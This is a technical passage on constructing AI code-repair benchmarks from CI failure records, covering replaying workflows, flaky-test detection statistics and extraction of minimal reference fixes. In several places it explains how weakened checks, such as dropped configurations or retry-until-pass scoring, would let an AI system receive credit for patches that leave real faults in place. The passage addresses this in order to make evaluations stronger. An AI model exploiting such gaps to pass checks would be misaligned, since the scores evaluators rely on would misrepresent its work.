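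However, the builder does not control the machine. GitHub updates its runners, so old code may run with newer tools each time. Muna and colleagues acknowledge that the same configuration can behave differently in a copy of the project or at a later date. They also count a repair as unsuccessful if GitHub cannot start the run, so an infrastructure fault lowers the AI system's score.

If a benchmark checks only tests or compilation, a local container is the better choice, because the builder can save it with everything installed. If the benchmark requires the whole workflow to pass, GitHub's runners are more realistic, because act and ActionsRemaker leave out features that ordinary workflows use.

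### Simplifying the workflow

A workflow that tests code on three operating systems with four Python versions each creates twelve jobs. Each job takes computing time and can fail independently, so benchmark builders usually reduce the workflow before replaying it.

Saavedra and colleagues set the operating system to `ubuntu-latest`, use only the first entry of the matrix, and keep only the jobs that run tests, plus any jobs those depend on. This excludes bugs that appear only on Windows and formatting checks that run in separate jobs, which is acceptable for a collection of bugs that make tests fail.

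Muna and colleagues want to preserve more of the original run, so they leave the commands for installing, building, checking and testing unchanged, along with the tool settings and the order of the jobs. They keep only the workflow that failed, change its trigger to a single push, and remove steps that publish files or releases. They also remove operating systems and Python versions that they consider redundant.

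To check whether the simplified workflow is equivalent to the original, they run the developers' fix under it and keep the instance only if the outcome, pass or fail, matches that of the original workflow.

This test is useful but does not prove that the two workflows are equivalent. For example, commit 4 on the Farebox branch passes under Python 3.12 but fails under Python 3.13 because of the missing module. If the builder keeps only the Python 3.12 job, the developers' fix, commit 5, passes under both the original workflow and the simplified one. The instance therefore meets the test, even though commit 4 no longer fails under the simplified workflow. Muna and colleagues would catch this later because they also run the failing commit under the simplified workflow before release.

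Commit 3 would satisfy both checks because it fails under Python 3.12, where it calculates the wrong fare, and commit 5 passes. But the missing module is no longer part of the task, so an AI system could correct the age limit, leave the broken import in place and receive credit for a patch that the original workflow would reject.

A builder can prevent this by keeping every configuration that failed in the original run. Keeping some that passed is also safer, because otherwise a patch could fix Python 3.13 and break Python 3.12 unnoticed. Muna and colleagues describe their scoring as a complete re-execution of the original workflow, which is accurate only if the configurations they removed would always pass or fail together with the ones they kept.

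Changing the trigger from a pull request to a push can also change the result. For a pull request, GitHub normally tests a temporary merge with the main branch, while for a push it tests the branch alone. A failure caused by a clash with newer code on the main branch therefore disappears. Some steps also run only for pull requests, and the simplified workflow will skip them unless the builder adjusts their conditions. Running the failing commit reveals the problem if the run now passes, but not if only one of several failures has disappeared.

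### When a replay counts as faithful

The easiest thing to compare is the *exit status*, the code a program returns to show whether it succeeded. CI services use it to mark each job as passed or failed. It works for any kind of check, including formatting and installation, which makes it convenient for a benchmark like CI-Repair-Bench. It is usually sufficient for the passing version but is weak evidence for the failing version, because a job can fail in many ways. For example, the Farebox crash caused by a missing function has the same exit status as Monday's wrong fare.

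Muna and colleagues also exclude instances with new, unrelated failures, but do not describe how they detect these failures. Since their benchmark gives the AI system the original log, automatically comparing that log with the new one would help.

BugSwarm and ActionsRemaker compare *test results* (the test counts and the names of the failed tests) for both jobs of a pair. This would expose the Farebox crash, because the old log lists a failed test and the new one ends before any test starts. Comparing test results takes the builder more work, since every test framework prints them differently. BugSwarm's analyser has separate rules for JUnit and TestNG in Java, and for four frameworks in Python.

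Even if the same tests fail in both runs, they may fail for different reasons. A test that once failed because of a wrong fare might now fail because it cannot reach a web service. Comparing the error messages would reveal the difference.

The method also has less to compare when the original failure did not involve a test, as in 1,666 of BugSwarm's 3,091 reproduced pairs. In 690 of those, the build ended in an error, typically because of a dependency problem. Suppose the original build failed because two libraries clashed, and today the installation fails because a download server has closed. Neither log contains test results, so the failing jobs look alike. The passing job provides some protection because it probably needs the same server and would now fail too.

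For compilation errors, builders can compare *compiler diagnostics*, the messages in which a compiler names the file, the line and the type of error. Li and colleagues require the replay to produce the errors they extracted from the original log, and the code to compile without those errors once the fix is applied. Fu and colleagues compare the type and location of each error and the build stage in which it occurred, after removing differences such as timestamps and machine-specific file paths. Comparing diagnostics is more exact than comparing test names, but it works only for compilation. It can also reject a good replay if a newer compiler words or classifies the same error differently.

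One matching replay may be a matter of luck, so builders repeat the execution, as the next section describes.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

The published success rates range from about 6% to 92%, but the builders tried to replay different things and defined success differently.

| Tool or benchmark | What its builders tried to replay | What counted as success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
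| BugSwarm | Pairs of Travis CI jobs in Java and Python | Both new logs match the originals in at least one of five attempts | 3,091 of 55,586 (5.56%) |
| GitBug-Actions | Test workflows on the latest commits of Go projects | The replay produces test results | 1,626 of 3,465 (46.9%) |
| ActionsRemaker | Pairs of GitHub Actions jobs, about half of them chosen by hand | Both new logs match the originals | 130 of 180 (72.2%) |
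| ComBench | C and C++ compilation errors with a known fix | The same errors appear before the fix and not after it | 200 of 262 (76.3%) |
| PhantomRun | Failing builds from four embedded projects | Compilation runs to the end and either passes or fails | 4,248 of 4,628 (91.8%) |

PhantomRun has the highest reconstruction rate and the loosest definition of success. Fu and colleagues count a build as reconstructed if the compilation stage finishes with any outcome, so a build that originally failed and now passes would count. They never run the tests, which might have been flaky or needed a database.

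Fu and colleagues compared 50 of the reconstructions with the original logs. The outcome was the same in 49 cases, and the diagnostics also matched in 47. If diagnostics match at the same rate across all the reconstructed builds, PhantomRun reproduced the original errors in about 86% of its attempts. This estimate is uncertain because the sample is small and 44 of the 50 builds came from just two projects, Zephyr and RTEMS. With a sample of this size, the true share of matching diagnostics could plausibly be anywhere between 83% and 99%.

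ActionsRemaker and BugSwarm are more alike, since both replay pairs of jobs and compare test results. Zhu and colleagues call ActionsRemaker's rate "dramatically higher" than BugSwarm's. The tool may explain part of the difference, but the two sets of pairs also differ in ways that favour ActionsRemaker.

Zhu and colleagues chose 87 of the 180 pairs by hand, from 11 projects that use features ActionsRemaker is supposed to handle. They mined the other 93 from popular Java projects, after removing pairs with unsupported actions, unsupported operating systems or missing logs. Selecting pairs this way is sensible for testing whether the tool works as its developers intended, but it does not estimate how many pairs an ordinary mining run would yield. Tomassi and colleagues also filtered their pairs, but they then worked through all the remaining ones until they ran out of time, with 45,679 not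 yet attempted.

Large projects also affect the two rates differently. Zhu and colleagues took at most three mined pairs from each project, while Tomassi and colleagues set no limit, and some projects supplied thousands of candidates. One large project that depends on a closed server can add thousands of failures to BugSwarm's total. Counting projects instead of pairs narrows the gap. ActionsRemaker reproduced at least one pair in 43 of 67 projects (64%). BugSwarm reproduced at least one in 160 of the 453 projects that had pairs to try (35%), and that share could only rise as Tomassi and colleagues tried the remaining pairs.

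Age probably matters most. The pairs that BugSwarm reproduced date from 2015 to 2018, so some were several years old when Tomassi and colleagues published their results. Zhu and colleagues needed the original logs, which GitHub keeps for up to 90 days, so most of their pairs were probably less than three months old.

### What goes wrong

The causes of failure also suggest that age matters. Tomassi and colleagues took a random sample of 100 pairs that BugSwarm had failed to reproduce and read the logs of all 200 jobs. They found these causes:

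- 59 jobs could not install a dependency, because it was missing or incompatible.
- 57 had a dead link or a network problem.
- 38 failed when travis-build tried to generate the script.
- 22 had a problem specific to the project.
- 14 did not finish in the time allowed.
- 4 did not have the necessary permissions.

These add up to 194 because the remaining six jobs did reproduce and only their partners failed. In most of the failed pairs, neither job ran as before, so the requirement that both jobs reproduce explains very little of BugSwarm's low rate.

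Dependencies, links and network problems account for 116 of the 194 failures. A better replay tool could not have prevented most of these unless somebody had saved the missing files. The tool's developers can, however, fix the 38 failures in script generation.

The most common problem in ActionsRemaker's 50 failed pairs was mismatched test results, which affected 23 pairs. Zhu and colleagues attribute most of these mismatches to flaky tests, such as one in Apache Lucene that failed in the original run but fails only sometimes in the replay. Another ten pairs needed software that was missing from ActionsRemaker's images, such as the MySQL database or the Android development kit. Only eight failed because a dependency or outside service was unavailable. Six more failed because of the tool itself, and the last three were unusual cases.

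We would expect this pattern from recent runs, since most of their libraries are still available. But the comparison is rough, because the two groups classified failures differently, and Tomassi and colleagues believe some of their unreproducible pairs were flaky.

Embedded projects have further difficulties. Of PhantomRun's 380 failures, 129 were due to missing hardware and 72 to compilers and related tools that the public cannot obtain. Without that hardware or those tools, a rerun would have failed even on the day of the original run, and checking for them in advance could have excluded many of these builds. Another 103 failed because a package source had closed or become outdated, and 57 because the build relied on something the CI files did not mention.

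Results can also vary greatly between projects that use the same tool. Li and colleagues reproduced all 19 of their candidates from OpenSSL, an encryption library, but only 12 of 42 from Bitcoin's software. Before committing to a project, a builder can replay a few of its pairs and see how many work.

It also helps to replay each pair soon after mining it, when the libraries are most likely to be available, and to save the container as soon as the replay succeeds. GitBug-Actions saves its containers this way, but the commits in its trial were already about nine months old.

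## Detecting and excluding flaky runs

A pair can replay perfectly by chance, even when there is no repair between its two versions. Benchmark builders find such pairs by repeating the runs, and they can also look up developers' earlier reruns.

### How chance gets into a pair

Farebox has a test that downloads a list of public holidays, and the download sometimes times out. Chance can affect a pair in three ways:

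- **The recorded failure was chance.** The code was correct, but the download timed out. An AI system that changes nothing will usually pass, so the pair is useless.
- **The recorded pass was chance.** The program has a real fault that appears only in some runs, for example because two parts of it occasionally write to the same file at once. The developer tries something that doesn't help, and the next run happens to pass. The supposed fix leaves the fault in place, so this pair is useless too.
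- **A real bug sits beside an unrelated flaky test.** The wrong fare for six-year-olds makes one test fail every time, while the holiday test fails now and then, both before and after the correction. This is a good task, as long as the holiday test does not decide which patches pass.

To tell a flaky result from a real repair, a benchmark builder needs to run the versions before and after the developer's change repeatedly and record each test's results separately. If the original failure or success was chance, the change made no difference, so both versions fail equally often. A low failure rate means the original failure was the accident, and a high one means the success was. After a real repair, at least one test fails much less often than before.

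Some real repairs fix intermittent faults. If a test failed in 30% of runs before the change and never fails after it, the developer probably fixed something. But the pair makes a poor benchmark task, because a patch that does nothing would pass 70% of the time.

Failures without new code are common. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues found that 33.8% of failing streaks began on the same commit as the last success, mostly in runs not triggered by a push. *REAP* (2026), which describes a benchmark made from developers' everyday use of coding agents, warns that a temporary infrastructure problem can get a flaky test accepted as a FAIL_TO_PASS test.

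### What re-run records show

GitHub lets developers run a workflow again on the same commit for 30 days after the first run. Every such repetition is a free test for flakiness, because the code is the same and the project has already paid for the computing time. In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, Wenhao Ge and Chen Zhang used these records to study 1,960 Java projects from September 2023 to August 2024. Their method needs only GitHub's API:

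1. Pick out the runs whose `run_attempt` field is greater than 1.
2. Download the result of every job in every attempt.
3. Ignore results that do not come from a complete execution, such as "cancelled", "skipped" or "action required".
4. Mark a job as flaky if it failed in one attempt and succeeded in another.

GitHub marks runs from first-time contributors "action required" until a maintainer approves them, and it records the approved run as a second attempt. Ge and Zhang found 155,488 repeated runs (3.2% of all runs), of which 102,878 were of this kind. After they removed these, 52,610 runs remained, and 35,634 of those (67.73%) had at least one flaky job. The flaky runs came from 1,005 projects.

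Developers mostly rerun failures they already suspect are flaky, and here they reran only about 1% of all runs, so this result does not mean that two thirds of all CI failures are flaky. Studies of other services found lower rates. *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (2023) examined OpenStack, a large cloud-software project whose developers can request a "recheck", and found that 42% of rechecked failures turned into successes. *Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI* (2020) found that 4,586 of 8,384 builds with test failures (55%) passed when restarted. For failed dependency installations, however, the rate was above 78%, so developers seem to be better at recognising a bad download than a flaky test.

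Ge and Zhang sorted the flaky failures into 15 categories by matching messages in the logs. Flaky tests account for 64.99% of these failures, network problems for 15.8% and problems fetching dependencies for 6.32%. Compilation (0.82%) and static analysis (0.66%), which examines code without running it, also sometimes fail by chance, for instance because of a corrupted cache. A benchmark that runs only tests, in a saved container without internet access, avoids most of the network and dependency failures. One that requires the whole workflow to pass on GitHub's machines is exposed to all 15 categories.

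A further 4.7% of the failures come from settings outside the repository, such as a missing label on a pull request or an expired password token. These workflows later succeeded because somebody corrected the setting and ran them again, not by chance. The distinction matters little to a benchmark builder, because nobody repaired the code in either case.

If a pair's failing job passed in another attempt on the same commit, the builder should drop the pair or at least read both logs. The logs also list the tests whose results changed, and the builder can look for those tests in the project's other failures. The records are much less useful as proof of stability, because nobody repeats most runs, and 10,406 of the 35,634 flaky runs (29%) needed more than one repetition before the result changed, with a maximum of 20.

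### Predicting flakiness from one failure

Ge and Zhang also trained a program, FlakeDetector, to judge from a single failed job whether the failure was flaky. An accurate detector would save benchmark builders a lot of computing time.

One half of the program extracts the error messages from the log, replaces details such as timestamps with placeholders, and finds the most similar earlier failures. If most of those were flaky, the new one probably is too. The other half uses facts about the developer, the change and the project, such as the number of changed lines and the recent failure rate. Each half produces a score, and the program uses a weighted average of the two to decide whether the failure is flaky.

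To train and test it, Ge and Zhang labelled failed jobs from ten projects. They counted a failure as flaky if the job had passed when a developer reran it. They then reran the other jobs themselves, up to ten times each, and found 83 more flaky failures. In total, they labelled 4,193 of 61,350 failures (7%) as flaky, with rates between 1% and 32% in individual projects.

Finally, Ge and Zhang read the logs of 50 jobs that had failed all ten times and judged four of them to be flaky. They consider their labels "sufficiently reliable", but four in 50 is worrying. If the same share applies to all of the roughly 57,000 failures labelled as genuine, about 4,600 are flaky, which is more than the number labelled as flaky. A sample of 50 is too small for a firm estimate, but it suggests that even ten repetitions can miss many flaky failures.

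Measured against these labels, the best version of FlakeDetector has an average F1 score of 0.803, compared with 0.667 for an earlier method. F1 combines precision and recall. This version's precision averages 0.734, so about 27 of every 100 failures it flags are genuine rather than flaky, and its recall averages 0.914, so it misses about 9 of every 100 flaky failures. Other versions reach a precision of 0.766 or a recall of 0.915. The best version's F1 score varies widely by project, from 0.59 to 0.97.

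Discarding every flagged failure would remove many real bugs, and those bugs would probably not be a random sample. In most of the projects, the detector's most informative input was a "trust score" based on the committer's earlier builds, so it may flag some developers' mistakes more often than others'. It makes more sense to use the detector to decide which failures to rerun first.

### The K-run rule

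Most builders run each version several times and keep the instance only if all the results are identical. *SWE-Bench++* (2025), a benchmark generated automatically from public repositories, uses three runs. BugSwarm and GitBug-Actions use five, and *SWE-sweep* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can find and fix bugs on their own, uses ten. For CI-Repair-Bench, Muna and colleagues exclude instances with inconsistent outcomes, but their description of this step doesn't give the number of runs.

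In BugSwarm, Tomassi and colleagues found only 97 flaky pairs among the 3,091 that reproduced at least once. Surprised by the low number, they suspected that five runs were too few and that some pairs they had classed as unreproducible were flaky. They were probably right. A pair that matches the original logs in 10% of replays has a 59% chance of never matching in five attempts, in which case BugSwarm counts it as unreproducible. A pair that matches in 95% of replays has a 77% chance of matching all five times and being counted as fully reproducible, so the "flaky" label mostly applies to pairs between these extremes.

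Durieux and Abreu objected in *Critical Review of BugSwarm for Fault Localization and Program Repair* (2019) that 142 pairs in BugSwarm had not reproduced all five times. Tomassi and Rubio-González replied in *A Note About* (2019) that the collection had always included flaky pairs, and confirmed the figure of 142 for version 1.0.1. The total was still 3,091 pairs, so apparently 45 had moved from "reproducible" to "flaky" since the original count.

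For GitBug-Actions, Saavedra and colleagues removed 6 of 33 candidates (18%) because of flaky tests. This rate isn't directly comparable to BugSwarm's 3%, because the candidates came from a different kind of search. They ran 9,567 commits themselves and picked out the few whose results looked like a bug fix. If one correct commit in a thousand fails by chance, about ten of the 9,567 will look broken, and any that precede a suitable change become candidates. In BugSwarm, a failure had to match the one in the original log, so a chance failure in a single replay could not create a candidate.

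### How much K clean runs prove

Let q be the probability that a correct version fails in one run. If the runs are independent, the version passes all K runs with probability (1 − q)^K. At q = 5%, the five-run rule (K = 5) therefore accepts 0.95^5, or about 77%, of such versions.

The same formula gives the number of runs needed to see at least one failure with a chosen probability c:

K ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − q)

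For c = 95% and q = 5%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the builder needs 59 runs.

In practice, the builder doesn't know q, the probability that a run fails, and has to estimate its upper limit from a series of clean runs. At 95% confidence, five clean runs exclude any q that would produce such a series less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − q)^5 = 0.05 gives q ≈ 45%, so a version that fails 40% of the time could still pass all five runs.

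| Runs (K) | Chance that a version with q = 5% passes them all | Chance that a version with q = 1% passes them all | Failure rates excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 97% | Above 63% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | Above 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | Above 26% |
| 59 | 5% | 55% | Above 5% |
| 299 | Almost zero | 5% | Above 1% |

For large K, the limit in the last column is close to 3/K, so halving it takes twice as many runs. The same arithmetic applies to patches. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, tested 59 accepted patches under a stricter network setting, and none failed. This excluded only failure rates above 4.95%, and they would have needed 99 patches to exclude rates above 3%.

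Many flaky tests fail far less often than once in twenty runs. In *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025) ran the tests of 23 releases of Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers, 10,000 times per release, using about 70 years of processor time. They found 62 flaky tests among 27,026, with a median failure rate of 9 in 10,000 for the flaky tests. A thousand runs would have less than a 10% chance of exposing a test that fails once in 10,000. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier study, FlakeFlagger, in which 10, 100 and 1,000 runs found about 26%, 45% and 67% of the known flaky tests.

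### Why the passing version needs more runs

Suppose the holiday test fails in 5% of runs, and the miner selected a pair because of one of those failures. If the builder reruns the failing version, the test will pass 95% of the time, so a single rerun is usually enough to show that the failure was flaky. The chance of five more failures in a row is 0.05^5, or about three in ten million. But if the builder runs the passing version five times, the test will pass every time in 77% of cases, and the flakiness will go undetected. Rerunning the failing version is more effective here because the test passes much more often than it fails.

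Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, ran each of 876,186 tests from 22,352 projects 400 times, half in a fixed order and half in random order, and found 7,571 flaky tests. Excluding tests whose result depends on the order, rerunning a failed test once is enough in most cases to show with 95% confidence that the failure was flaky, but it takes 170 runs to be equally sure that a passing test is not flaky.

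Rerunning the failing version once would still not be enough for a benchmark. Flaky tests that fail often produce more failure records than those that fail rarely, so they are overrepresented among the failures a miner collects. Five repetitions of the failing version is a reasonable number, since 99% of flaky jobs in Ge and Zhang's preliminary analysis succeeded within five. But five can easily miss a failing version that passes only occasionally. If a patch that does nothing would pass in 5% of runs, all five repetitions fail 77% of the time and the flakiness goes undetected.

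A builder with limited computing time could therefore run the failing version five times and use the remaining time to run the version with the reference fix. If Farebox's checks take four minutes, 59 runs take just under four hours. That is feasible for a few hundred instances but probably not for every candidate, so it makes sense to first apply the filters that need less computing time. *REAP* checks prompts and the relevance of tests before it repeats any run.

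Harsher conditions can reduce the number of runs needed to detect flakiness. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a textbook, calculates that 99% confidence takes 458 runs at a failure rate of 1%, but only 13 if harsher testing raises the rate to 30%. A builder might restrict the processor, run more tests in parallel or shuffle their order. But this can also produce failures that never occur in normal use. Kim and colleagues saw less flakiness in Qiskit when they reduced the number of tests running in parallel, which its developers had told them was higher than normal for the project. It is safer to use harsh conditions to find suspicious tests, then confirm that they are flaky under the conditions in which the benchmark will run.

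### Many reliable tests make an unreliable run

An instance usually requires every test to pass, so its failure rate depends on the size of the test suite. Suppose a project has 2,000 tests, each of which fails once in 10,000 runs. Each test seems reliable, but the probability that all 2,000 pass is 0.9999^2000, or 82%. About 18% of runs of the suite therefore fail, probably because of a different test each time.

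There is a 63% chance that at least one of five runs of this suite will fail, so the K-run rule would probably reject the instance. The builder would have identified only one or two of the 2,000 tests responsible, and removing those would hardly change the failure rate.

The calculation assumes that the tests fail independently, but they often don't. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry and Kapfhammer, 2025) found that 75% of 810 flaky tests belonged to clusters that tended to fail together, mostly because of network trouble or unstable outside services. The clusters contained 13.5 tests on average. If the 2,000 tests always failed in groups of that size, there would be about 148 separate sources of failure, and only 1.5% of runs would fail. Clusters are also easier to deal with, since cutting off or replacing one outside service may stabilise a dozen tests at once.

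### Spreading runs over machines and days

Runs can also depend on each other. If a builder starts all five on the same machine within ten minutes, they share a network connection, disk and time of day. Gruber and colleagues noticed that every run on one machine would sometimes fail for a while, for instance because Python's package installer could not fetch a library. They therefore divided each series of 200 runs into ten batches of 20, on different machines and several hours apart. For 2,158 of the flaky tests (28%), the result changed only between batches, so a builder who did all the runs in a single batch would have missed them.

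The time of day can have the same effect. For example, a Farebox test that checks the off-peak fare without setting the time might fail from 16:00 to 19:00 every day. Five runs in quick succession at a random time of day would have about an 87% chance of all passing, compared with 51% for five runs at separate random times. Kim and colleagues note that their own formulas underestimate the number of runs needed when failures cluster, because clustering leaves longer stretches without failures.

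Ding and colleagues found a case in which even six identical results were misleading. They re-ran 1,929 old evaluations of AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. Only two evaluations, both of the same task, varied within a set of three runs. But in 23 evaluations, all six runs contradicted the original verdict. For seven of these, all of one task from the web framework Django, the contradiction disappeared on a second machine. They could not determine the cause.

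A builder with ten runs available would learn more from doing two a day on different machines than from doing all ten in one evening. The days should include a weekend and, if possible, the end of a month, because tests that handle dates tend to fail then. If the runs stretch over months without a saved environment, environment drift can also change the results, though it usually changes them lastingly rather than making them switch back and forth.

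### What to exclude

Saavedra and colleagues drop the whole instance when a result is flaky, which is the simplest response. This is right when the recorded failure or pass was due to chance. But it also discards real bugs whose test suites happen to contain a flaky test. Large test suites are the most likely to contain one, so large projects lose the most instances.

Dropping only the flaky test keeps the bug in the benchmark. *SWE-sweep* drops either the test or the whole instance, depending on which test is flaky. It runs the project's existing tests ten times and ignores any that do not pass every time. It also runs the tests that reveal the bug ten times with the reference fix applied, and discards the whole instance if any of them fails even once. This is a good rule, because a task can do without a flaky existing test but still needs the tests that reveal the bug. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025)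 runs the tests "several times" to check that they pass consistently, and people then remove tests that are irrelevant or too broad.

Removing a test can let a patch break the behavior it checked without being detected. It can also make other tests fail. Of the flaky tests that Gruber and colleagues found, 59% depended on the order of execution, and at least 738 of these needed another test to run first, for example to open a database connection. If a builder deletes the test that opens the connection, the test that needs it will fail every time. The remaining tests therefore need a new series of runs after any removal.

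In a benchmark like CI-Repair-Bench, where the whole workflow has to pass, the builder can't remove a test without changing the workflow or the project's test settings. A builder who wants to leave both unchanged has to drop the instance.

Another option is to keep the flaky test and score each patch by majority vote over three runs. If a correct patch fails each run independently with probability q, it loses the vote with probability 3q² − 2q³. This is 0.7% at q = 5%, but still 8.6% at q = 18%, the rate for the suite of 2,000 tests. Voting also triples the number of runs per evaluation, and it helps little when the same broken server makes all three fail.

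Retrying until a run passes takes less compute, but it favours wrong patches. A correct patch that fails in 5% of runs will almost certainly pass within three attempts, but a wrong patch that fails in 80% of runs also has about a 50% chance of passing. Gruber and colleagues warn that developers who retry this way can hide real faults in the program, because not every flaky result comes from a badly written test.

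Retries are even more harmful when the builder uses them to check the reference fix. Ding and colleagues mention an AI training pipeline that reruns a failed reference fix up to ten times. If one success in ten attempts is enough, a fix that works only 30% of the time has a 97% chance of being accepted. The K-run rule with K = 10 would almost always reject it.

BugSwarm labels flaky pairs instead of dropping them. This suits researchers who study flakiness, but anyone who wants stable tasks has to know about the label and filter by it. For a benchmark with a single published score, removing unstable instances before release is better. Ding and colleagues recommend choosing the number of repetitions in advance and running the reference fix that many times before any other comparison. They add that the builder should report how this filtering changed the set of tasks, because the remaining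 instances are no longer a fair sample of the original set.

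## Checking each instance and isolating its fix

Each remaining candidate now has two versions that run with stable results. The builder still has to check that the pair makes a solvable task and work out which of the developers' changes fixed the failure.

### The acceptance test

An instance has to meet three conditions:

- The failing version fails for the reason given in the original log.
- With the reference fix, it passes every required check.
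- The reference fix causes no new failure.

In CI-Repair-Bench, the last condition adds little, because Muna and colleagues require every job in the workflow to pass, which already rules out a new failure in any of them. It matters more when the oracle is a set of selected tests. The builder then needs a list of the tests that passed before the repair, but if the failing version crashed during installation, no tests ran. The builder can instead list the tests that pass in the developers' passing version, since these should also pass with the reference fix. Comparing the number of tests run also helps, because a change that stops half of them from running can still end in a pass.

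*BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) adds two useful checks for repair tasks. The program uses AI agents to build benchmarks from a researcher's written description, and it takes its tasks from ordinary repositories instead of CI records. The first check is that the grader must reject an empty patch, because a broken script could accept any patch. The second is that the failure must return when the fix is removed, which shows that the fix ended the failure rather than some other difference between the two set-ups.

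One of their instances comes from 52North/sos, a Java project. A developer's commit with the message "Fix bug with observation identifier becoming too long" contained the repair and a new test for it. The agent split the commit into a test patch and a fix patch, and BenchMeUp confirmed that the new test fails without the fix and passes with it. Madeiral and colleagues do a similar check for pass-pass pairs.

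### Why the passing commit is a poor reference fix

The simplest reference fix would be the whole difference between the failing and passing versions, since applying it is already known to make the checks pass. But Muna and colleagues point out that the passing commit may also contain refactoring, formatting, new features, library updates and general maintenance.

BugSwarm packages both versions in full and leaves its users to separate the repair from unrelated changes. Durieux and Abreu found that its diffs average 1,026 lines, compared with 4 in Defects4J and 8 in Bears. This comparison is a little unfair, because Defects4J's creators had already removed unrelated changes from their patches, and a few very large diffs can raise an average substantially. Still, reading a thousand lines per instance to find out what the task is would be impractical.

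An oversized reference fix doesn't change which patches pass, because an AI system's patch doesn't have to resemble it, though the checks may still reject some valid repairs. But it distorts other measurements. Muna and colleagues also report how often the file an AI system suspects most is in the reference fix, which was 45% of the time for GPT-5-mini. If the reference fix includes an unrelated edit to a README file, a system that blames the README gets credit.

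A builder also has to choose how to calculate the difference between the two versions. For one pair from the Ansible project, Durieux and Abreu saw 494 changes to the changelog on GitHub, but none when they compared the files inside the BugSwarm image. They found no explanation. Tomassi and Rubio-González mention in their reply that GitHub offers a "3-dot" diff while BugSwarm's website shows a "2-dot" diff, which is the likely reason. A 3-dot diff starts from the last ancestor that the two commits share, so it can list changes that both versions already contain if developers rewrote the branch between the commits. A reference fix needs a 2-dot diff, which compares the two versions directly.

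### Extracting the fix

For CI-Repair-Bench, Muna and colleagues extract the fix in four steps:

1. Use the logs of the failed jobs, the workflow's steps and the list of changed files to select the changes related to the failure.
2. Apply the selected changes to the failing commit bit by bit.
3. Run the complete workflow to see whether it passes.
4. Keep the smallest set of changes that passes.

Commits 3 and 5 on the Farebox branch differ in the age limit, the import of `cgi` and some renamed functions. Since the logs of commit 3 show a wrong fare and a missing module, the builder selects the changes to the age limit and the import. When the builder corrects only the age limit, the Python 3.12 job passes but the other job still fails. Both pass once the builder also deletes the import. The reference fix is these two changes, without the renamed functions.

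Adding changes until the workflow passes produces a set that works but may not be the smallest. To check, the builder can remove one change at a time from the finished fix and re-run the workflow. If the workflow still passes, the builder leaves that change out. The builder repeats this until every remaining change is necessary. For ten changes, one round takes ten runs, while trying every combination would take 1,023.

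Removing changes one at a time can leave unrelated edits in the fix. If a developer renamed a function in one file and updated the call to it in another, removing either edit alone would break the program, so both would stay even if neither affected the failure. The builder has to treat such edits as a single change. The smallest passing set can also omit part of the real repair. If the Farebox developer had corrected the same age limit in a second function that has no test, the workflow would pass without that correction, and the reference fix would leave it out.

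Some reference fixes also contain changes that the developers never made. If updated packages cause another failure in the rebuilt environment, Muna and colleagues may add a repair for it. They therefore describe their fixes as approximating the smallest change that makes the workflow pass.

### A formatting failure in Diffusers

The first record in Muna and colleagues' published dataset comes from Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models. The workflow "Run code quality checks" failed on a branch called `ipadapterfaceid`, where a contributor was adding a feature. The same pair is in *lca ci builds repair*, the dataset Bogomolov and colleagues published for Long Code Arena. Their copy contains the developers' complete diff, so comparing the two shows what the extraction removed.

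The failed step runs two commands of Ruff, a tool for Python code. `ruff check` looks for violations of coding rules, and `ruff format --check` tests whether the layout is correct. The next passing commit changed two files:

- In a Python file, the contributor put the imports in the right order, corrected the indentation of a bracket and added a missing space. This took eight deleted and eight added lines.
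- In a README file, the contributor replaced a file path in an example with the name of the new feature.

These Ruff commands check only Python code, so the README edit can't have fixed the failure. CI-Repair-Bench leaves it out and keeps the contributor's changes to the Python file as they were. This was an easy case, because the repair and the unrelated edit were in separate files.

In the fourth record, from the web framework Sanic, a test failed under Python 3.12 and the developers rewrote it. Their diff also raises Sanic's version number from 23.12.0 to 23.12.1. CI-Repair-Bench's reference fix keeps this change, although the test seems unlikely to need it, so the fix is probably not the smallest one.

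The Sanic record's diff is also backwards: it lowers the version number and restores the old test. A comparison with Long Code Arena's copies shows the same problem in at least six of the first ten records. Git would fail to apply such a patch to the failing version, which lacks the lines the patch deletes. The published repair scores don't depend on this field, because GitHub runs the workflow on the AI system's own patch, but anyone repeating the acceptance test must reverse these diffs first. An automatic check that each stored fix applies to its failing version would catch the mistake.

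### Failures hidden behind the first error

The Diffusers workflow runs its commands with `bash -e`, which ends the step when a command fails. `ruff check` checks the order of imports, and `ruff format` checks the bracket and the space. If the imports made the first command fail, the second never ran, and the log doesn't include the bracket or space errors. An AI system that fixed every error in the log would then fail on the second command.

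GitHub Actions can also hide failures by skipping or cancelling whole steps and jobs. By default, a step runs only if no previous step has failed, according to documentation that a user quotes in *Future steps still running after previous ones failed*, a thread on GitHub's forum. If a job fails, GitHub skips all jobs that depend on it unless a condition overrides this, as GitHub's *Using jobs in a workflow* explains. When one job in a matrix fails, GitHub normally cancels the others that are still running. In *ci: do not cancel all jobs of a matrix if one fails*, Philippe Blain turned this off for the Git project because a failed installation on one platform could stop the tests on all the others. Sanic's workflow has 22 jobs in one matrix and leaves cancellation on, so the failure under Python 3.12 is little evidence of whether the jobs still running at the time would have passed.

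One failure can hide another, which complicates the extraction. Suppose Farebox tested only on Python 3.13. Commit 3 would crash because of the missing module before any test could start, and the log wouldn't show the wrong fare. A builder who selected changes from that log would choose only the one that deletes the import, and the next run would fail with the wrong fare. Correcting only the age limit would appear to achieve nothing, since the program would still crash. So the builder has to read the new log after each run and select again. Taking changes out of a complete fix avoids the problem, because no other failure remains to hide the effect of the missing change.

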